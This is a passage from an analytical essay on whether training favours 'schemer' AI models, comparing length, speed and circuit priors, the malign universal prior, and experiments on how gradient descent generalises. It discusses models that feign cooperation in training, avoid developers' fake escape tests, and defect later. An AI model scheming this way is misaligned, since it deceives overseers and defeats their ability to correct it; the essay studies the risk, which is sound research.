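Another commenter argued that networks generalise because compression replaces many separate solutions with one, and that general-purpose search should appear in them for the same reason. Suppose that a model can handle each task with either 500 bits of special habits or a 20-bit goal, which fits into a slot in a shared planner of 100,000 bits. For 100 tasks, the habits take 50,000 bits and the planner with its goals takes 102,000. For 1,000 tasks, the totals are 500,000 and 120,000. A length prior would therefore favour a goal slot in a model that does many different things, if a general planner can do them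 all well.

Hubinger offers the division into three parts as a concrete picture. He doesn't expect real models to divide so neatly, but he thinks the conclusions will carry over to messier systems. If a model had no separate slot for its goal, we could still ask whether the shortest schemer is shorter than the shortest non-schemer, but we could no longer answer by comparing their goals.

### Models that are close enough

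Greenblatt mainly objected that the calculation allows only one goal that scores well without scheming. A model's picture of the world might contain many things that correlate very closely with reward, and pursuing any of them could earn a high enough score. Models that pursued different ones would behave differently in new situations, so most wouldn't have exactly the intended goal. But they wouldn't be schemers, and some might be safe enough in practice, for instance because they care only about the near future.

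Hubinger agreed. He said he had used the simplest possible model to show that a counting argument can be consistent with how networks generalise, and that more realistic assumptions quickly make the mathematics difficult.

The correction could be large. If a million schemer goals each take 10 bits more than the intended goal, the odds favour scheming by about 1,000 to 1. Adding about 1,000 non-schemer goals as short as the intended one makes the odds even.

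Fewer such goals remain as the tests get harder, and the ever harder training that Hubinger assumes would remove most of them. For example, developers could change the reward recorded in a computer without changing people's instructions, which would distinguish a model that pursues the recorded reward from one that follows instructions. But a perfect schemer passes every such test. If half the close substitutes fail and all the schemers pass, the odds of scheming roughly double. Under Hubinger's assumptions, better tests can therefore make it *more* likely that the model that passes is a schemer, which would not happen if the tests also caught schemers.

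Greenblatt restated the argument in terms of what a network computes. He considered a random linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a network's internal signals with random weights. He expects a capable network to make many predictions about the distant future while computing its answers, but it needs to compute a near-perfect match for reward only once. A random probe is therefore much more likely to depend mainly on long-run outcomes than to match reward. This is closer to real networks than a list of English words is. But training doesn't choose a probe at random and then make it the model's goal, and Greenblatt acknowledged that people could reasonably dispute his assumptions that the model has a goal slot and explicitly reasons about its training.

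### Code length and parameters

Hubinger measures the simplicity of a network's algorithm by the length of the code needed to write it in a programming language. This length depends on the language, just as Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of universal machine. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) describes the prior's dependence on the machine as a well-known problem.

Carlsmith finds it more useful to measure an algorithm's simplicity by how many parameters a network uses to encode it. This avoids an arbitrary choice of programming language. It also explains why training might favour simpler algorithms, since using fewer parameters on one algorithm leaves more to improve performance elsewhere. Algorithms with shorter code may often need fewer parameters, but one with a short description in Python could be awkward to build from layers of multiplication and addition.

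Carlsmith also warns against calling a hypothesis simple only because it is probable. "The murderer is a man" needs less evidence than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because it covers more suspects. Similarly, "training produces a schemer" could be probable because it covers many models, even if no individual schemer has a short algorithm.

Counting parameter settings also changes Hubinger's claim that there is essentially one model with the intended goal built in. A critic objected that a network can implement the same goal with countless settings. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections gives a different setting that computes the same function. Hubinger replied that he had been explaining the argument at a very high level in a talk. Such swaps multiply the counts for schemers and other models by about the same factor, so they make little difference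 to the odds. Other kinds of redundancy might favour either schemers or other models, but nobody has measured them.

### How much a simple goal saves

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a concept like honesty could take up. If a network with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts of this complexity, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million parameters on average. Even if a schemer needed only one parameter for its goal and had no concept of honesty, it would save at most about a millionth of the network's parameters.

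A schemer also has to understand what its developers want in order to play along, so every kind of model needs that knowledge. The simplicity comparison therefore depends on how much complexity a model adds by pursuing something it already understands. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but someone who has learned both concepts doesn't obviously need more machinery to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

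A difference could remain if the model stores its concepts in something like a numbered database, with the simpler ones first. Pointing to item 15 takes 4 bits, while pointing to item 125,355 takes 17. A schemer could use whichever suitable goal has the shortest address, while a non-schemer would have to use the address of the intended goal. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best version of the simplicity argument, although he doubts that networks work much like databases.

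Carlsmith then puts a rough limit on the savings. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, 50 bits are enough to give each one its own address. At one parameter per bit, a schemer whose goal has the shortest address saves at most about 50 parameters compared with a model whose goal has a typical address. That is one part in 20 billion of a network with a trillion parameters, and he concludes that the differences are probably very small.

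Under a length prior, however, a goal that is 50 bits shorter is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times more likely, even though 50 bits is a negligible share of the network. Whether the saving matters this much in practice depends on how training works. If a shorter goal helps only by freeing 50 parameters for other uses, the gain in reward would be tiny and might barely change the odds. But suppose that training resembles drawing all the parameters at random until a set works. If a non-schemer needs 50 more parameters to fall in the right half of their range, a random draw will produce it 2⁵⁰ times less often than a schemer. Carlsmith's estimate therefore makes the argument from simplicity look weak only if training penalises each extra bit less than a length prior does.

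A commenter under *How likely is deceptive alignment?* questioned whether a schemer is any simpler than a model with the right goal. To do well in training, a schemer needs some way to refer to the training goal so it can plan to achieve it for now. A model with the right goal could use the same reference and simply pursue that goal.

Part of Hubinger's talk suggests a reply. He distinguishes a network's parameters, which stay fixed after training, from its activations, the temporary values it computes for each input. While running, a schemer can work out what its developers want, so its parameters don't have to contain a reference to it. But a model with a pointer could work it out in the same way, if "do what my developers want" is enough to guide it. Hubinger thinks a pointer this vague would go wrong in difficult cases, such as when it isn't clear whose instructions count. The size of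 the saving then depends on how many bits it takes to remove the ambiguity, which neither Hubinger nor the commenter estimated.

### Whether the ability to scheme is free

A schemer also has to reason about why reward will help it and when to stop cooperating. Carlsmith notes that this reasoning might need extra parameters as well as extra time to run. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, he said the extra reasoning seemed to him to matter more than the schemer's freedom to have a simple goal.

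Byrnes thinks that the ability to scheme shouldn't count against schemers, because the argument is about powerful AI. He accepts that a count of possible networks is evidence that a network *can't* deceive people or make long-term plans, since networks with random parameters can't, and neither could GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But once we assume an AI that has these abilities, it no longer matters how improbable they were. In terms of description length, the description of every model we are comparing already includes these abilities, so they cancel out of the odds. Byrnes also accepts that the count is negligible evidence of danger if there is some other reason to think that AIs won't scheme in this way.

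This argument is convincing for general abilities, such as predicting how people will react to a lie, but less so for whatever makes a model apply those abilities to its own training. A model with a goal slot and a general planner may need no extra bits for this, because the planner would work out that cooperation is useful as it works out any other plan. In a model made up of habits, the habit of cooperating for the sake of a later goal might have to be specified separately. If that takes 10 bits, the odds of scheming fall by a factor of 1,024.

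Making a goal long-term might also add complexity. Hubinger describes it as an easy change, in which a model that cares about gold coins in this episode comes to care about gold coins for ever. The commenter who raised the shared reference replied that the model first needs a conception of the long term. Some of its aims might also make sense only within a task. An urge to start wrapping up, for example, is useful near the end of an episode but has no obvious long-term version.

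Belrose and Pope offer another parody of the simplicity argument. A network that overfits could do something very simple outside its training data, such as always answering zero, while a network that generalises has to do something complicated. By this reasoning, overfitting is simpler, and we should expect SGD to produce it.

Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a quite different function doesn't seem simple. Code length supports his point when the data are regular. If a 100-bit rule gives the right answer every time in training, a program that follows the rule there and answers zero elsewhere needs the rule plus code to tell the two situations apart, so it is longer than a program that always follows the rule.

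A schemer behaves well in training and differently later, but one with a general planner doesn't need separate code for the switch. It follows one goal throughout and changes its behaviour when the best plan changes. The parody is therefore a poor comparison for a schemer with a goal slot, but a better one for a model without a goal slot.

### What a length prior implies by itself

A length prior alone implies only that the kind of model with the greater total weight is more probable. To tell which kind that is, we need to know how many goals each kind of model could have and how many bits each goal takes. The table uses invented figures, starting with 2³⁰ schemer goals (about a billion) and one intended goal. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

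| Added assumption | Odds of scheming |
|---|---|
| Each schemer goal takes 10 bits more than the intended goal | About 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 1,024 non-schemer goals score well and are as short as the intended goal | 1,024 to 1 |
| Scheming takes another 15 bits of machinery | 1 to 32 |

A length prior can strongly favour schemers if the intended goal is complicated, has few close substitutes, and is stored separately from a planner that can scheme without making the program longer. Without those assumptions, the same prior may favour schemers or non-schemers. A difference of a few dozen bits in program length is enough to reverse the answer, and nobody can yet measure the relevant parts of a large network that precisely.

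Hubinger expresses how far training favours a schemer over a model developers would want as the number of bits they are "underwater". At 10 bits, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a schemer, and he suggests that a modest step such as combining several models might be enough to overcome them. At 10,000 bits, the odds are about 10³⁰¹⁰ to 1, and developers might have to change training fundamentally. He says it is unclear where developers are between these two figures, but guesses that they are underwater.

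When a commenter asked what would happen if developers doubled or quadrupled the pressure against deception, Hubinger answered that this came to only one or two bits, and that he would be surprised if the gap were that small in either direction. He also gave some probabilities off the top of his head, not calculated from a number of bits, and asked readers not to take them too seriously. He put the chance of eventually getting a schemer at about 90% if developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments without limit, and at about 70% if they did the same with language modelling.

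## What changes when a prior penalises running time

A length prior gives a program the same weight whether it finishes in a second or runs for a billion years. This helps schemers if their goals are short to describe but require extra reasoning every time they act. If a prior also penalised computation, would it favour honest models instead?

### Levin's measure and the speed prior

Leonid Levin's measure of a program's cost adds its length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time:

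> Levin cost = length + log₂(number of steps)

A 100-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a penalty of 110. Doubling its running time or adding one bit of code raises the penalty by 1.

The logarithm makes sense if we are searching for a program that solves a problem. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe a search that works in numbered phases and gives shorter programs more time. In phase 20, for example, each 10-bit program runs for 1,024 steps and each 11-bit program for 512. These times double in the next phase. A program finishes in the first phase whose number is at least its Levin cost, so its Levin cost determines how soon the search finds it.

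A speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in *The Speed Prior* (2002) because the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. In *The New AI* (2003), he assumes that a machine with limited resources generates whatever we observe. He infers that the total probability of everything that takes more than *t* steps to compute should be at most inversely proportional to *t*.

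Filan and colleagues' version follows directly from Levin's measure:

> weight = 2^(−length) / number of steps

Suppose a schemer's program is 5 bits shorter than an honest model's program but takes 8 times as long to run. A length prior makes the schemer 32 times as likely as the honest model. This speed prior divides that ratio by 8, so the schemer is still 4 times as likely. If the schemer's program takes 64 times as long, the speed prior makes the schemer half as likely as the honest model, while the length prior still makes it 32 times as likely.

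Schmidhuber's original version counts length twice, so a program's weight is roughly 2^(−2 × length) divided by its number of steps. Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain it with a monkey that has to type a time limit before it types the program. If the program hasn't finished within that limit, the output is empty. If two programs take the same number of steps and one is 5 bits shorter, the shorter one gets about 1,000 times the weight.

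| Prior | Odds of schemer to honest model, 8 times slower | Odds, 64 times slower |
|---|---|---|
| Length prior | 32 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| Filan and colleagues' speed prior | 4 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior (roughly) | 128 to 1 | 16 to 1 |

Schmidhuber's speed prior favours the faster schemer even more than the length prior does. Anyone who claims that a speed prior would exclude schemers therefore has to specify which speed prior.

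Both speed priors are computable, unlike the universal prior, but Filan and colleagues prove that neither can be computed in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length). They also show that if some program generates a sequence in polynomial time, the number of errors their version makes grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

### The extra work of scheming

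A schemer takes extra time to reason about why to cooperate and when to stop, so there is some hope that selecting for speed could count against schemers. Hubinger discussed this hope in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) and *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022).

Lying also takes effort. Carlsmith gives the example of a murder investigation, in which an innocent person can remember what they did that night, while the murderer has to invent a story and keep it consistent. Similarly, an AI that deceives people has to keep track of both the truth and what it has told them.

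Carlsmith thinks it is probably easy for a sophisticated model to notice that playing along would help it, but harder to tell when to stop, because developers may present it with fake opportunities to escape that it has to avoid taking. He compares this to planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police keep trying to trick people into attempting one. Sabotaging research while under supervision would take even more work, but a schemer could choose not to do that.

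To estimate how much extra computation scheming requires, Carlsmith imagines a network that can carry out at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten of them, it uses about 0.1% of the computation. By his earlier estimate, a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He therefore guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a schemer's simpler goal, although he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". Both differences might also be too small to affect training.

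Levin's measure, however, reverses this comparison. Running for 0.1% longer raises a program's score by only about 0.0014, while saving a single bit of length lowers it by 1, nearly 700 times as much. In the earlier example, the schemer was 40 bits shorter than the model with a pointer to the intended goal. Filan and colleagues' speed prior would cancel that advantage only if the schemer took about a trillion times as long to run. Carlsmith's argument therefore depends on how much reward a model loses by giving up 0.1% of its computation, which a speed prior doesn't measure.

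The extra computation needed for deception may also become a smaller share of the total as models grow. Ten extra steps are 0.1% of 10,000 but 0.01% of 100,000. Deception may be easier for a more capable system too, as bluffing is for an adult playing against children. But Carlsmith notes that this depends on how capable the AI is compared with the people and AIs overseeing it, who may be improving as well.

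Memory could further reduce the extra computation that scheming requires. Hubinger points out that a model can work out once what its developers want, store the answer, and look it up whenever it needs it. Carlsmith replies that the model would still have to keep checking for opportunities to escape. He adds that once a model has stored the conclusion "do well in training", training might preserve that conclusion but remove the goal that led to it, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer.

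Developers could deliberately penalise computation more heavily. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) argues that penalising the computation a model uses during training disfavours deception, and *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) defends a similar view of priors that combine speed with simplicity. The main worry is that the resulting models would perform badly, and *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment* rejects the strategy for this reason.

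Hubinger illustrates the problem with a model that learns how balls bounce around in a box. If the balls hit only their close neighbours during training, the fastest program checks only for collisions between neighbours, and it fails once the balls mix. A simplicity prior would favour one general rule for any two balls. If the penalty on running time is strong enough, the model may become a table of memorised answers. More varied training data would help with the balls, and Hubinger doesn't consider the problem a decisive objection. He thinks favouring speed would probably make AI safer overall but might make it less competitive.

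### Whether the smallest circuit can deceive

A prior over circuits can penalise computation much more harshly. A circuit is a set of logic gates connected without loops, so each gate acts only once. A program can repeat a step a thousand times with one short instruction, but a circuit needs a thousand copies of the gates for that step. A circuit's size therefore reflects both how complicated a method is and how much computation it uses.

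A circuit-size prior gives less weight to circuits with more gates. Suppose each extra gate at least halves the weight, and a schemer needs 100 more gates than an honest model. The schemer is then at least 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely, even if both circuits have about a trillion gates. By contrast, adding 100 steps to a program that runs for a trillion steps would hardly change its weight under Filan and colleagues' speed prior.

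Paul Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem would never be deceptive. If part of a circuit does complicated reasoning about whether to predict well, and always decides to, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict well. The smaller circuit would also be safer, because it could never decide otherwise. He had no proof, and the deceptive reasoning might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could remove it.

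Hubinger argued in 2019 that the smallest circuit *can* be deceptive, because it might contain a learning procedure of its own:

1. For some sets of tasks, such as classifying images according to whatever training examples come with them, the smallest circuit that does well searches for a good model and then runs it.
2. For at least one of those tasks, the search finds a deceptive model.
3. We can combine all the tasks into one big task, which begins by selecting one of them.
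4. The smallest circuit that does well enough on the big task contains the same search, so it sometimes runs a deceptive model.

The argument works because the smallest circuit for finding a model doesn't necessarily find the smallest model. A quick search tends to find models that are easy to specify, so it may bring back the preference for simplicity that the circuit prior was supposed to counteract. The outer circuit in this example aims only to solve the task, but the model it finds may have a different goal.

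One commenter observed that the proof uses neither any property of deception nor the assumption that the circuit performs a search. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then some single task also has a deceptive smallest circuit. The reverse is trivially true, so these two open questions have the same answer. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be made more general, but said the details about search explain why its assumptions might hold.

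Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would need to search at all. The commenter argued that people use machine learning because they can't write down a good program for recognising images, but the smallest circuit could have the finished program built in. Hubinger replied that with enough tasks, storing a solution to each would take more gates than learning the solutions. For example, to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, a general method such as gradient descent would be hard to beat. The commenter accepted that a table of answers would take more gates but expected the best solution to be a collection of good shortcuts.

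I think Hubinger's argument is a good reason not to treat a circuit prior as a guarantee against deception, but it doesn't show that deceptive circuits are common. Nobody in the exchange produced a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

In 2024, while arguing with Belrose about counting arguments, Hubinger said he no longer thought a circuit prior might exclude deceptive alignment (his term for scheming). Finding any prior that reasonably rules it out seemed to him "quite out of reach". He was more hopeful about settling the question through experiments.

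### How the universal prior could deceive its user

Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior is malign, meaning that its predictions could come from beings who want to manipulate whoever uses it. The prior contains every program, including any that simulate such beings, so the danger doesn't depend on a developer training anything.

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets the argument out in detail. Suppose someone uses the universal prior to predict what a person will type next:

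1. The prior ignores running time, so a program that simulates a whole universe can have more weight than one that simulates a single room. A few simple laws and a simple starting state may take fewer bits to describe than everything in the room.
2. Some simple universes probably contain intelligent life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules.
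3. Inhabitants of such a universe might realise that a short program simulates their world and takes its output from one particular place in it, such as a certain cell. If they control that cell, they control the program's predictions.
4. They could simulate other universes, find someone who uses the universal prior for important decisions, and send that person correct predictions. Their program would then survive as new data eliminated its competitors.
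5. At a crucial moment they could send a prediction that serves their own goals. If the user is deciding which computer program to write and run, for instance, they might get the user to run one that creates copies of them.

Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could specify the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a place to read the output. He considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range. He thinks the data that identify an important decision made with the prior contain at least a million bytes. Any program that reproduces all those data has to be very long, so specifying a simulated universe adds little to its length.

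The amount of data matters a lot. If we only need the probability of 64 bits from a random-number generator, a program can list them in little more than 64 bits. Even Xu's 16-byte universe takes 128 bits, so it would have about 2⁶⁴ times less weight than that program.

The switch to deception needs no extra code, just as for a schemer with a general planner. Xu points out that the inhabitants decide for themselves when to switch.

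### The cost of finding the user

A stronger objection is that the inhabitants have to find the user among everyone they could simulate. If they divide their influence equally among a trillion possible users, each gets a trillionth of it, a penalty of about 40 bits. They also need to control the place the program takes its output from. In the Game of Life, for example, the simplest choice might be a cell read from the first moment, long before any life exists.

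An honest program that simulates our universe also has to specify where and when to find the person who is typing, which may take many bits. Xu therefore argues, following Christiano, that the bits needed to specify a place and time count against honest programs as well as manipulators.

The inhabitants can also concentrate on users who matter to them. Xu roughly guesses that only one universe in a million to one in a billion would use a version of the prior that gives the inhabitants a large weight, and that one decision in a thousand would be important. If the inhabitants ignore everything else, they gain a factor of a billion to a trillion, or about 30 to 40 bits. Nobody has counted all the bits needed by the best honest program and the best manipulative one.

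Critics can also object that the argument is circular. The inhabitants have a reason to interfere only if somebody relies on the universal prior, which nobody can compute exactly. A user who expects interference has a reason to ignore the predictions, and inhabitants who foresee this have less reason to interfere. The inhabitants also have to predict what their rivals in other universes will send, because that affects the predictions the user receives.

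Xu considers whether rival influences might cancel out. He replies that a single simple universe might dominate because a program's weight falls so quickly with its length, and that different inhabitants may care about different decisions. He also says that the argument needs only one simple universe with interested inhabitants. That makes it easier to find a manipulator, but the argument still requires a user worth manipulating.

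### What a penalty for time would do

Simulating a universe until its inhabitants start simulating other universes would take an enormous number of steps. Christiano blames the problem on "too much compute" and suspects that it disappears if we select only for computational efficiency.

Whether a speed prior keeps the simulation from dominating depends on the penalty. Suppose the simulation takes 10⁶⁰ steps and an honest program makes the same predictions in 10²⁰. Filan and colleagues' speed prior then reduces the simulation's relative weight by a factor of 10⁴⁰, equivalent to about 133 bits of length. That would outweigh the 30 to 40 bits the inhabitants gain by concentrating on important users. But if the simulation were 1,000 bits shorter than the honest program, it would still dominate. A penalty of one bit per step would give the simulation negligible weight, but it would also exclude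 most useful programs.

Greenblatt has pointed out that arguments about trained models don't depend on the universal prior being malign. Someone can dismiss the story about simulated universes and still worry that training will produce a schemer. Conversely, even if the story is correct, a neural network can't simulate a universe until life evolves, because it performs a fixed and far smaller amount of computation each time it runs.

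## Which networks gradient descent tends to find

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose argued that priors over programs don't apply to neural networks. She wrote that deep learning searches over the parameters of a circuit "of fixed structure, size, and runtime", whereas Solomonoff induction, speed priors and circuit priors compare programs or circuits that differ in size or running time.

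Hubinger replied that restricting the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size is trivially easy, and that he usually does so. Belrose didn't see how and asked for an example. The earlier case with strings of 20 bits is one, and it shows that a fixed size is compatible with a preference for simplicity. Fixed running time is more of a problem for speed priors, because a penalty for time can't separate two settings of the same network. (A language model that reasons in writing can spend longer on some answers, but only by running the network more times.)

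Belrose still has a point about the need for evidence from real networks. We assumed that the machine reading the 20-bit strings ignores the bits it doesn't need. Whether a real network ignores parameters in the same way depends on the network, and this affects which behaviours the most parameter settings produce. Belrose complained that Hubinger paid too little attention to research on how real networks generalise, and he replied that he works with such evidence all the time.

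### From parameters to functions

The parameter-function map takes each parameter setting to the function the network computes with it. As in the toy network with two parameters, many settings lead to the same function. Most of the networks in this research consist of units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling such a unit's inputs and halving its output leaves the network's answers unchanged. If a unit's input is always negative, its outgoing connections can have any strength without affecting the answers. So if we choose parameters uniformly, or from a bell curve as developers often do for starting values, some functions come up far more often than others.

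In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured how much more often a network with random parameters computes simple functions than complex ones. Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. These inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸), and the network can compute almost all of them. They drew its parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

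The counts closely followed Zipf's law, in which the second most common item appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Under this law, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ under a uniform prior over functions. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could greatly shorten their lists of answers. Changing the distribution of the parameters made very little difference.

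Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws can't reveal a function that appears once in 10²⁰. To explain the pattern, they use a general result about maps with many inputs for each output:

> probability of function *f* ≤ 2^(−*a* × complexity of *f* + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* depend on the network's design but not on the function, and the complexity is an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity. The formula resembles a length prior but sets only an upper limit, so complicated functions can't be common, but a particular simple function may still be rare. The network also generalised badly when the target function was complicated, so the bias towards simple functions helps only to the extent that real problems are simple.

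The sampled networks were untrained. To apply the result to training, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples roughly uniformly from the parameter settings that fit the data.

### A million trained networks

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested that assumption on larger networks. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They used 10,000 training images and stopped as soon as the network got all of them right. They recorded its answers on 100 test images and treated each of the roughly 10³⁰ possible patterns of answers as a separate function. They repeated the training a million times from different starting values to estimate how likely SGD was to produce each pattern.

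Mingard and colleagues compared the probability that SGD produces each pattern with the probability of getting it by drawing parameters at random and keeping only the settings that fit the training data. The same few tens of patterns accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. For these patterns the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although an average pattern has a probability of only 10⁻³⁰. Random draws misclassified 1.61% of the test images, and SGD misclassified 1.88%. On a small dataset of radar measurements, a variant of SGD did better, with an error rate of 4.59% compared with 5.41% for random draws. The researchers concluded that the parameter-function map is the main source of inductive bias and that SGD adds smaller corrections.

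The number 10⁻³⁰ makes the agreement look more surprising than it is. Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole pattern is roughly the product of the probabilities for each image. Any two methods that classify about 98% of images correctly, and tend to get the same images wrong, will therefore agree on the common patterns. But a function drawn uniformly from those that fit the data would not be right 98% of the time. More than half of the possible patterns contain between 47 and 53 mistakes, and only about one in 10²⁵ contains three or fewer.

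A more serious limitation is that the comparison used a Gaussian process instead of real networks drawn at random. Drawing networks until one got every label right was infeasible, because a network that guesses at random would get 10,000 labels right with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that matches random networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the argument therefore doesn't apply to practical networks.

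### Training by guessing

With a small enough training set, researchers can sample real networks at random until one fits the data. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks by "guess and check", choosing every parameter at random, testing the network on the training data, and starting again unless it got every answer right. If each answer is a coin toss, a guess gets 16 labels right about once in 65,000 attempts and 32 labels right about once in 4 billion, so they used between 2 and 32 training images.

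Chiang and colleagues used a version of LeNet, an early image classifier, with more than 10,000 parameters. They showed that it could get every training image right and all 10,000 test images wrong, so its design didn't force it to generalise. But the guessed networks did about as well on test images as networks that SGD had trained to a similar loss. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that parameter settings that generalise well take up far more of parameter space than settings that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. For larger training sets, they tried other methods that don't use gradients, such as changing one parameter at a time, and again found similar performance. They acknowledged that these experiments don't test the volume hypothesis directly.

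Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and found a flaw in it. They collected 2,000 networks with each method for 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

| How the network got its parameters | Average accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, with Chiang and colleagues' starting values | 83.6% |
| SGD, with standard starting values | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues started SGD with every parameter between −1 and 1, an unusually wide range. Large parameters produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the answers are right. The slope of the loss then almost vanishes, and training effectively stops. With standard starting values, SGD keeps adjusting the network after it has fitted the data and moves the boundary between the two digits further from the training images. Guess and check isn't affected, because scaling up a layer in this kind of network doesn't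 change which digit it picks.

These figures roughly separate the effect of the architecture from that of SGD. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy, and choosing random parameters that fit 16 images gives 83%, so the architecture alone accounts for a large improvement. Using SGD instead removes almost four-fifths of the remaining errors. Peleg and Hein infer that the parameter settings SGD finds occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data. At least in this experiment, SGD does not behave like a random draw from the low-loss settings, which is how one commenter on Bensinger's essay had described it.

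### Wider and deeper networks

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the network to further separate the effects of SGD from those of the architecture. Widening the layers made SGD generalise better but left guess and check mostly unchanged, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made both methods generalise worse by similar amounts, which suggests that the architecture is responsible, though they don't claim that depth always hurts.

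In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that the difference between the two methods can depend on the network's width. They studied a simplified network that fills in missing numbers in a table. Suppose we know that each row of a table is a multiple of the others. If the first row is 1, 2 and the second row starts with 3, the missing number is 6. The network can represent any table, including one with −50 in the empty space, so fitting the three known numbers doesn't guarantee the right answer.

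Earlier work had proved that gradient descent finds good answers to problems of this kind. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a method that ignores the training data. Roughly, each number that a very wide random network produces is the sum of many unrelated terms, so the numbers become independent of one another. Keeping only the draws that match 1, 2 and 3 then doesn't help predict the fourth number. Depth has the opposite effect. When many random layers are multiplied together, the rows of the resulting table tend to become multiples of one another. For one version of the network, Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check becomes perfect as layers are added.

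*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) explains why random draws can work in ordinary networks. It considers a uniform draw from all the parameter settings that fit the data, and assumes that a much smaller network could also have produced those data. For example, a network might have ten layers of 1,000 units each, with an output that depends on only ten units per layer. Each layer has a million incoming connections, but only 10,000 of them lead to those ten units and need roughly the right values. The other 990,000 lead to units that don't affect the output, so they can have any value. They correspond to the padding in a fixed-length program, and the small network corresponds to the short piece of code.

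If the small network has width *w* and depth *d*, and the large one has width *W* and depth *D*, the bound for *n* training examples is:

> share of wrong answers ≲ *w* × *d* × *W* × *D* / *n*

This leaves out constants and logarithms. For *w* = 10, *d* = 3, *W* = 1,000 and *D* = 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has more than nine million parameters. Because the numerator includes *W*, the guarantee gets weaker as the network gets wider, so it doesn't conflict with the proof about tables. Madhow and Wang show that a version of the result holds if an adversary corrupts some of the training labels.

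Random draws can therefore generalise without an optimiser. But nobody can train a large network this way, and the theorem doesn't establish how far gradient descent departs from such a draw.

### Poisoned networks

Tom Goldstein's group trained "poisoned" networks, whose loss rewards mistakes on held-out examples. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) compared the volume of the basins, the regions around a solution where the loss stays low, for poisoned and ordinary networks trained on photographs of house numbers. The ordinary networks' basins were larger by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude.

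Ordinary basins need to be only slightly wider to produce a difference that large. Doubling the radius multiplies a circle's area by 4 and a ball's volume by 8. With a million parameters, increasing the radius by 2.3% multiplies the volume by 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* also reports results from training one network with 11 methods that use gradients and 2 that don't. With every method, the network generalised far better than a linear model, though some methods worked better than others. This is further evidence that much of the inductive bias comes from the shape of the loss rather than from a special property of SGD.

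The odds of landing in a poisoned basin also depend on how many basins of each kind there are, so comparing the size of one poisoned basin with one ordinary basin isn't enough. The same was true of harmful and harmless programs. If there were 10¹²⁰⁰⁰ poisoned basins for every ordinary one, training would be far more likely to land in a poisoned basin, even if each were on average 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times smaller. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) similarly argues, in defence of the volume hypothesis, that the basins that generalise can be individually small as long as there are many of them.

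The poisoned networks' small volume also didn't stop gradient descent from finding them once they had lower loss than the alternatives. Gradient descent can follow the slope of the loss into a region so small that a random draw would practically never hit it. Volume helps predict what training finds when the candidates have the same loss.

### Why some solutions have more volume

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory relates the volume around a solution to how the loss changes near it. The introductory essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* uses the theory to argue that generalisation "is not just a question of broad basins".

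Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by its only parameter, *w*, twice, so that overall it multiplies the input by *w*². If *w* can be anything from −1 to 1, 10% of that range gives a multiplier within 0.01 of 0, but only about 2% gives one within 0.01 of 1/4.

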